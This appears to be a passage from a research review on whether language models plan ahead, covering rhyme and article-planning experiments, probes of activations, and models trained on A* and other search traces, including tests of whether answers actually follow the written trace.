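The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in some poems, or Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from end to end, because both Haiku and the transcoder are proprietary. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a version of the line-break test on open models with open transcoders. The size of the effect differed by six orders of magnitude between transcoders, so a tester can't use it to compare how much two models plan. The method also starts from features that promote a rhyming word, so it would miss a plan stored in any other form.

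### Why "an" comes before "accountant"

The Haiku findings inspired Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning. A model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and must shape the words leading up to it, which they call backward planning.

Their simplest test needs only one word of foresight. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models, they traced these steps at the word "is":

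1. Features for accounting become active.
2. They activate features that promote "accountant" and words beginning with "acc".
3. These activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

Of the 458 descriptions in the full test, 353 called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The cases that call for "an" are therefore more informative. In a similar test, the model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" rather than the more common "are".

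| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when it should | Writes "is" when it should | Planning features active when "an" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never | Few |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just under half the time | Many fewer when the model fails |
| 8B | Sometimes | Always | Many fewer when the model fails |
| 14B | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many, whether or not it succeeds |

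The small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result early enough to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number of animals. When they had to produce the verb themselves, the weaker models wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

To test whether the planning features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. In the "an" cases, zeroing the features lowered the probability of the right article, and multiplying them raised it considerably. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither edit had much effect in the "a" cases, presumably because a model can write the more common article by default.

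A further test indicates that the planning features work largely through other features, such as those that promote "an". A simpler explanation of the results was that the vector for "accountant" might point partly toward "an", so that strengthening it promotes the article directly. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

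A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That is less plausible for "is 1 dog", but there the verb might determine the number rather than the reverse. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's the Plan?* by asking Gemma3 27B a question about seven keys, four of them lost. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%, although the right answer is three. When they wrote "is" for the model without steering, it never continued with "1". The steering had therefore changed the planned number as well as the verb. Each model needs this control, since the largest Qwen-3 models often do write "1" after a wrong "is".

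Even the 14B model plans ahead inconsistently. In Spanish, the article depends on the gender of the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for this task, and none of the Qwen-3 models they tested wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. In Chinese, the measure word before a noun similarly depends on the noun. Swapping the planning features between two sentences produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, but this test used only ten sentences.

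### Most couplets need less planning than Haiku used

Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires looking one word ahead, but a rhyme may be eight or ten words away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and found that the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of planning the rhyme when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal the line is almost over directed its attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the sound to match. When they strengthened these features early in the line, models larger than 0.6B produced a rhyme more than two words too soon.

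Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. The words before the rhyme also changed, but there was little evidence of backward planning, because the new words didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered toward the new rhyme, the model was equally likely to produce it after either version of the line.

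Some features for particular words became active shortly before the word itself. In children's stories, strengthening a feature for "night" or "dream" could lead a model to write "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But at most 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and had a context adapted to it. This looks more like preparing a short phrase than planning a line.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn an "-ick" rhyme into an "-ain" rhyme, they added this vector at one position near the end of the first line:

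s = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ain" lines − average activations for "-ick" lines)

After steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. But the last word of the line was the only position where steering worked in every model. A model has to represent the sound of "brick" at that word whether or not it plans, and changing the sound there is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that improvised would also use the "-ain" sound from that word when it later produced a rhyme. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

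This may also explain why patching the line break redirected the rhyme in only one of the models that Ma and Rui tested. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when they blocked attention to the last word alone or the line break alone, but not when they blocked both. If patching the line break doesn't change the rhyme, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no plan, since it can get the same information from the word before.

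The better evidence for planning comes from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, and had each model complete them without the first line. The models had no first line to rhyme with, yet all 23 chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line did lead toward the rhyme. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led toward that rhyme about as strongly.

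The topic could explain part of this result. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be followed by a line about stars or darkness, and "light" is a natural ending for such a line even if the model never planned it. Steering reduces this problem because it leaves the first line unchanged, but the added vector may still encode some of the topic. The results also don't directly contradict Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen's test still required a rhyme, and a model that has to rhyme can often find one for almost any context. Maar and colleagues removed that requirement, so their test could detect a much weaker influence on the wording.

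The models also seem to plan for a rhyme sound more often than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered toward "light" rather than "night", or the reverse, the probability of the target word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, they traced much of the rhyme effect to two attention heads that read from the end of the first line. In four couplets, patching those heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second.

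### Planning and improvising in the same program

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure that doesn't assume how far ahead a model plans. The model counts as planning if a feature meets two criteria. First, the feature must promote a token that appears later in the output. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position must remove that later token from the output and change both the next token and at least one token between the two. If the feature affects only the choice of the later token, immediately before the model writes it, the model counts as improvising.

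Checking every feature at every position would take about 42 million tests for a 100-token prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. So the researchers first isolated the features that explain the next token, then tested related ones in groups. They left a case undecided if the later token was already in the prompt or if the edit produced nonsense.

Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Some features responded to the sound of "grab it" and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to", but they affected the choice of "habit" only at the last word. So a model can improvise a satisfactory couplet that ends in one of the words Haiku had considered. But the criteria test for a particular later word, so they could miss the looser plans for a sound that Maar and colleagues describe.

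On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned ahead. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The correct code ends with `key=lambda x: x[1]`, where 1 refers to the second element because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma before `key`, a feature promoting "1" was already active, eight tokens early. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed the test. In another task, the model wrote `digits` to call `sort` on it. When they suppressed the feature for "sort", the model began with `max` instead, and this program also failed.

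A third example is less convincing. The model had to write code to compute tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" back to the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. But at that point the model has combined information from different words only once, and it can't use any words after "find". If the instructions mention tetrahedral numbers only later, the first layer has no information about which formula is needed. Subtracting a vector there might disrupt how the model processes the task and lead it to write simpler code, which is what it wrote. Excluding nonsensical outputs doesn't rule out this kind of damage. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would be a useful control.

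The model switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. A version without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) also planned. It still solved the tasks that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning, which suggests that instruction tuning improved the model's existing ability to plan.

### Longer horizons

Some studies measure how far ahead a model's activations can be used to predict its output, whether or not they cause that output. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of two models as they wrote out their reasoning for 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on the tasks to make planning as likely as possible.

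In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. All the digits are in the prompt, so a model could in principle have the answer before it starts writing. But in the specially trained model, the probe could read the answer only once the written count was complete. Its accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, after the model had counted the second-last digit, and 97% after the last.

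For ordinary text in the reasoning, probes reading the specially trained model's activations had the right token among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often beyond that. They could predict further ahead mainly on tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often guess the final answer early, but these guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues think the early guesses reflect a vague impression of the answer rather than a planned argument.

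The probes also predicted how long the reasoning would be in the digit-counting task, but they only needed the length of the input to do so, because a longer sequence takes longer to count. This result therefore doesn't show that the model planned the whole response. In a task where the length of the reasoning couldn't be inferred from the length of the input, the predictions were unreliable.

A model that plans only a short way ahead in one task may plan further in another, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* shows by comparing grammar with path-finding. In a grammar, the next token usually depends on nearby ones, so looking further ahead helps little. Most of the models in these studies also have at most 32 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra's results on long chains of facts suggest that newer models can do much more before they write anything, though the task doesn't test whether a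 model prepares a later sentence.

### Continuations that the model does not write

A model that plans one word, however far ahead, is looking ahead along only one continuation. Search would also involve continuations that the model considers and rejects, and there is less evidence about those.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* offers some. Its researchers trained a network to compress blocks of activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much the code for one block reveals about the code for another:

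I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and the sum covers all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the two blocks are unrelated. On short path-finding problems, the activations before the answer shared 7.6 times as much information with correct routes that the model didn't write as with decoy routes. On long problems, the ratio was only 1.45.

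The models therefore distinguished correct alternatives from incorrect ones, at least when the routes were short. But this measure doesn't show that the alternatives affected the choice of route. A network that computes every reachable node, as in path merging, would contain the same kind of information about all the correct routes without comparing them.

Even reading an unchosen route from activations is hard. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a probe could identify the continuation of an option that a language model had not picked. The probe had to be right on both problems in a pair, and it succeeded on 2% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

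A follow-up experiment also showed that a probe may be able to identify the unchosen option by elimination if it can tell which one the model chose. Sion therefore built pairs of problems in which the model chooses A both times, but the route that continues is B in one problem and C in the other. The activations that stood for B and C were exactly the same in both problems, so a probe that used only these and the choice would give the same answer twice and be right only once. Any accuracy above 50% had to come from something else in the activations. The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, which is compatible with chance. Since the probe passed checks on information known to be present, this is some evidence that the model has no easily readable representation of the alternatives.

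The Haiku experiment, by contrast, found alternatives that affect the output but did not show that the model evaluates where they lead. A tester could look for such an evaluation by making a candidate harder to reach without making it less relevant, for example by forbidding comparisons in the second line. Carrots would still suggest rabbits, but the instruction would rule out "like a starving rabbit". If the model ranks candidates by the lines they permit, the "rabbit" features should weaken relative to "habit" at the line break, before the model starts the second line. If it ranks them only by association, the "rabbit" features should stay as strong as before, and the model would have to find another way to reach "rabbit" or switch to another rhyme partway through the line. The tester would need many couplets, including some where the forbidden construction suits neither word, to check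 that the instruction itself doesn't shift the ranking.

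## Models trained on written search traces

When a model writes out a search before it answers, anyone can read the options it rejected, which are hard to find in its activations. But text that looks like a search doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. The model may have reached its answer in its activations, or with a heuristic, and written the text only because its training data contained similar text.

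### Turning A* into text

To find a shortest path, A* keeps a list, called the frontier, of squares it has found but not yet examined. For each square it adds the number of steps from the start, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h:

f = g + h

It then examines the square with the lowest total, adds that square's open neighbours to the frontier, and repeats until it examines the goal. In a maze, h is usually the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

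In this three-by-three maze, the start is in column 0 and row 2, and the goal is in column 1 and row 0:

```
2  S # .
1  . . .
0  . G .
   0 1 2
```

In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues turned such searches into training text. The word "create" marks a square being added to the frontier, and "close" marks it being examined. The numbers after each word are the square's column and row, then g and h, each with a "c" in front.

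| Trace | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Adds the start |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Examines the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Adds its only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Examines that neighbour |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Adds the square below, with a total of 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Adds the square to the right, also with a total of 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie in favour of the square below |
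| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Adds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Examines the goal and stops |

The plan comes last and lists the squares on the route: 0 2, 0 1, 0 0, 1 0. The route through 1 1 is equally short.

If a model writes out a search trace and uses each line to produce the next, it is searching at run time, and its number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can compute in sequence.

### Searchformer and Stream of Search

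Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to write a search trace and then a plan, and compared them with transformers that wrote only the plan. In mazes, the smallest model trained with traces (15 million parameters) did better than a plan-only model with 175 million parameters, especially when training data was scarce. The plan-only models also got worse much faster as the mazes grew.

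The gains were smaller in Sokoban, on 7 × 7 boards with two boxes. Each model had 64 attempts at each of 200 new puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt gave a shortest solution.

| What the model writes | Parameters | Puzzles solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 90.0% |
| Plan only | About 750 million | 92.2% |
| Trace, then plan | 45 million | 90.8% |
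| Trace, then plan | 175 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened trace, then plan (Searchformer) | 45 million | 93.7% |

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach in *Stream of Search* with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained a model on text from several simple search strategies, including wrong turns and backtracking. This model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on optimal solutions. After further training to improve its answers, it solved 36% of previously unsolved problems.

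### What using fewer steps than A* shows

To make Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each training puzzle from the 45-million-parameter model. If the shortest answer with an optimal plan was shorter than the original training text, it replaced that text. They then trained the model on the new collection. They went through this process three times. For puzzles it solved optimally, the final model's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

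Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such a model "more optimal" than A*, which provably finds a shortest path. To guarantee this, A* has to examine every state whose total (the distance so far plus the estimated distance remaining) is below the length of the best solution. A model can skip some of these states and still find the same plan, but the plan is then no longer guaranteed to be the shortest. Shorter traces also don't mean less computation, because the model needs a forward pass for every token.

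The A* program also used a crude estimate for Sokoban. It matched each box to the nearest target and added up the distances, ignoring walls. A better estimate would have shortened the program's traces. Searchformer may have learned one, in which case it performs a real search guided by a learned heuristic. It may instead find the plan in some other way and write less. Its accuracy and the length of its traces don't show which it does, and Lehnert and colleagues scored each plan without checking whether the trace led to it.

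### Correct plans after invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did check the traces. They trained a model from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares with A* traces and plans, using the design of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reduced vocabulary. A program replayed every trace the model wrote and rejected it if any step broke the rules of A*, for example by examining a square that was not on the frontier. It also rejected traces that led to a different plan from the one the model gave. A plan counted as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it wasn't the shortest.

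A model trained on mazes without loops solved 79.9% of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7% of its correct plans followed a valid trace. Another model, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls like those of Lehnert and colleagues, solved 56.2%, and only 81.1% of its correct plans did.

The gap widened on harder problems. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model only on mazes where the A* trace had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 51.8% of correct plans did, and the share of mazes solved fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

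This test is strict because one illegal step in a distant part of the maze invalidates the whole trace, even if the plan came from the rest of it. Mismatches between trace and plan are better evidence that the plan did not come from the trace. In 8.2% of the first model's answers and 6.7% of the second's, the trace followed the rules of A*, but the model gave a different plan from the one the trace led to.

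### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct plan but came with the trace of a search through a different maze. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on four kinds of new maze. The researchers didn't report results for a plan-only model trained on mazes with random walls.

| Training mazes | Text before the plan | No loops | No loops, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
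|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| No loops | Correct trace | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No loops | Swapped trace | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct trace | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped trace | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped models never wrote a trace that was valid for the maze they were given, so they cannot have derived their plans from their traces. They still did about as well as the other models, or better.

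Rewarding correct plans through reinforcement learning didn't reliably make traces more valid. For the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces, it raised accuracy on that type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

It is less clear why swapped traces help at all. They give the model more positions at which to compute, and a trace from another maze still contains general information, such as which squares are neighbours. A small model trained from scratch may benefit more from that information than from an example of search.

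Another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. It solved 99.7% of new mazes without loops with no traces, and 98.0% with swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% with no traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. So swapped traces gave this model no advantage over writing the plan directly, while correct traces helped considerably on the mazes that were still difficult.

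### Trace length and difficulty

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's trace largely doesn't depend on the difficulty of the problem, though people often interpret a longer trace as a sign that the model is working harder on a harder problem. They compared the lengths of the models' traces and the A* traces for the same mazes. Across all test mazes, the linear correlation was 0.01 for the model trained on mazes without loops and 0.20 for the one trained on mazes with random walls.

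Trace length can track difficulty on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones a long trace may only mean that the model is making no progress. On mazes like those in its training data, the length of the first model's traces tracked difficulty almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation disappeared (0.02) on mazes with random walls, but the model solved none of those, so the comparison covers only failed attempts. The model also solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls in the way, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

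### Arithmetic that needs more steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with school arithmetic. Two of them had also worked on the maze study. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. One problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees, which takes five operations. All results are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

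The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems of up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Operations needed | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 36.6 | 58.2 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
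| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The swapped model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always answering zero as the number of operations increased. Its average of 82% on problems of up to 15 operations seems to agree with the maze study, but most of those problems are short.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same size, while the harder arithmetic problems need more operations in sequence. Text about another problem can't store this problem's intermediate results. It gives the network more positions to compute in, but no more layers at each one. The extra positions may be enough for a maze, where a network can extend many partial routes at the same time, as in path merging. They help much less in a long calculation where each result depends on the one before. Nobody has examined the maze models' internal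 computation to confirm that they work this way.

The results without traces suggest a second reason. Swapped traces helped only the small maze model, which could hardly learn the task from plans alone. The arithmetic model and Qwen3-8B did well on easy problems without traces. Both explanations fit the conclusion that a model needs the content of a trace when the problem requires more sequential steps than the model can compute without writing them down.

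### Useful traces that fail the check

An invalid trace can still contribute to the answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces after jumbling the words and numbers in roughly the first 30% of sentences. None of its traces was valid, but it got 74.9% of 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% for the model without traces. The jumbled sentences still contained the right names and values, and the rest of each trace was intact.

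Even in the model trained only on correct traces, 0.5% of correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 followed an invalid trace. But in many of the 750 cases at 23 operations, the answer could still have come from the trace. In 234, a step used the wrong quantity without changing the result, typically because that quantity happened to have the right value. In 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero.

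A clean trace can also suggest more planning than there was. iGSM models compute only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces with unnecessary steps, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of them, compared with 99.9% after normal training. They also asked the normally trained model about a different quantity without changing the rest of the problem. The share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% in ordinary problems, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distractions. Most of these steps led toward the quantity in the original question. Still, over 90% of the traces contained only what the new question required, so the model usually adjusted to the new goal.

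### Choosing where to search next

In all these experiments the prompt contains the whole problem, so a model could find the answer without its trace. *Transformers in the Dark* removes this possibility by showing the model only the branches it has reached in a tree. The model starts at the root. At each turn it chooses a node, and a program reveals that node's children and a rough estimate of its value.

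The researchers trained small transformers to imitate several search strategies:

- Uniform leaf sampling picks any node on the frontier at random.
- Greedy leaf sampling picks a node whose parent has the highest estimated value.
- Uniform path sampling starts at the root and picks a random branch at each fork until it reaches the frontier.
- UCT, a rule used in Monte Carlo tree search, also starts at the root but chooses the branch with the highest value of v + c√(ln N / n). Here v is the branch's value so far, n is how often the search has taken it, N is how often the search has reached the fork, and c sets how strongly the rule favours neglected branches.

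They proved that an idealised transformer can carry out the first two strategies exactly with three layers and the others with twelve. They also trained eight-layer models on binary trees of depth 6 with eight rewards and a limit of 50 turns. The models found rewards about as well as the strategies they imitated. Their choices nearly matched those of the two leaf strategies but differed much more from those of the path strategies.

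The models could handle trees somewhat deeper than those in training, but they did worse as the trees got deeper. Extra depth was harder than the other changes the researchers tried, such as fewer rewards or more turns.

Training on search records also helped an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, get from one academic paper to another through the papers' co-authors. It found the target paper in 26% of attempts before training and 50% afterwards. When an outside UCT program chose the next paper for the trained model, the rate was 55%, a difference within the margin of error.

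These models use the text in their context, because it is their only source of information about the tree. But in the tree experiments the model only decides where to look next, while the program supplies the options, their consequences and their values. For greedy leaf sampling, a simple rule is enough to make that choice.

### Search trees in a model's reasoning

Large reasoning models write their searches in ordinary language, which no program can replay. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used another language model to convert the reasoning into trees. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models on a version of four-in-a-row with a 4 × 9 board, where players can place a piece on any empty square. In a sample of 140 traces, the extracted tree had the same maximum depth as a human reader's tree in 98.6%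 of cases and matched it completely in 75%.

The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often a model won.

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of each tree best predicted the move a model played. They scored positions with a formula h that counts features such as three pieces in a row, and compared several ways of using the scores. Suppose a model considers moves A and B and writes down one reply to each (the scores are invented):

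| Move | Score after the move | Score after the opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

A myopic chooser looks only at the position right after its own move and prefers A. A full-tree chooser assumes the opponent will reply as written and prefers B. A third chooser mixes the two scores:

V = (1 − γ) × score after the move + γ × score after the reply

This gives 5 − 4γ for A and 3 − γ for B, so the chooser favors B when γ exceeds 2/3. Each chooser picks a move with probability proportional to e^V. The researchers fitted the weights in h, and γ where it applied, to each language model's moves.

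The myopic chooser predicted the moves better than the full-tree chooser for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic chooser was correct in 1,236 cases, and only the full-tree chooser was correct in 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, it was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the rest.

This comparison may be unfair to the full-tree chooser. A model usually writes replies to only some of its candidate moves, so the full-tree chooser compares some positions after the opponent's reply with others before it. This can make the moves the model examined most closely look worse. The myopic chooser also searches, though only one move deep, since it compares several moves by the positions they lead to.

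Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had each model choose a move again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, because the model could otherwise copy the move from them.

| What else they removed | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0.0% to 1.2% |
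| Only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

The models therefore used what they had written about the chosen move, but hardly needed the deeper analysis when the rest of the text was present. The deeper analysis may still have had an influence, because a remaining paragraph might contain a verdict such as "this move is strong" that the model reached by considering the opponent's replies. To check, a tester would have to remove the deeper analysis before the model writes its verdict, then let the model continue. The experiment covered a single game and only models from 2025 or earlier.

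### Testing whether the answer follows the trace

A tester who can check each step should report what share of correct answers have valid traces at each level of difficulty, and should separate errors that could affect the answer from harmless ones. But a valid trace doesn't prove that the model used it, because the model could find a route in its activations and then write a perfect A* trace that has no effect on its answer.

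Editing the trace is a more direct test. In the three-by-three maze, the trace above reaches the goal through 0 0. The tester can replace it with an equally valid trace that goes through 1 1, then let the model write the plan. If the model reads its plan from the trace, it should switch to the route through 1 1. If it finds the route some other way, it should often keep the one it would have chosen anyway. Both traces are correct, so a change of route can't be a reaction to an error in the trace. The test needs many mazes with tied routes, because a model that ignores its trace will sometimes pick the new route by chance.

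The tester can also cut the trace short and require an answer immediately. If the model depends on the written search, its accuracy should stay low until the trace reaches the goal. If it is as accurate after the first few lines as with the full trace, it didn't need the rest. Since a model may do badly because it has never seen an unfinished trace, the tester should train a copy on traces cut at random points.

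For a game, the tester can compare choosers as Chen and colleagues did, but should first check that the method can identify which chooser produced a known set of moves. Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each chooser, and their procedure identified the right chooser for 12 of 13 models. It would also help to use only positions where the written tree covers replies to every candidate move and the myopic and full-tree choosers prefer different moves.

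To test whether a rejected move affects a model's choice, the tester should rewrite the model's discussion of that move so that it appears to win by force. A model that compares the lines it has written should then switch to that move, unless it checks the claim against the board and finds the mistake. The tester can avoid this complication by choosing positions where the rejected move really does win but the model overlooked the win, and inserting the correct line. Deleting the discussion is less informative. It seldom changes the choice, but a real comparison would give the same result, because the best move is still the best without its rival.
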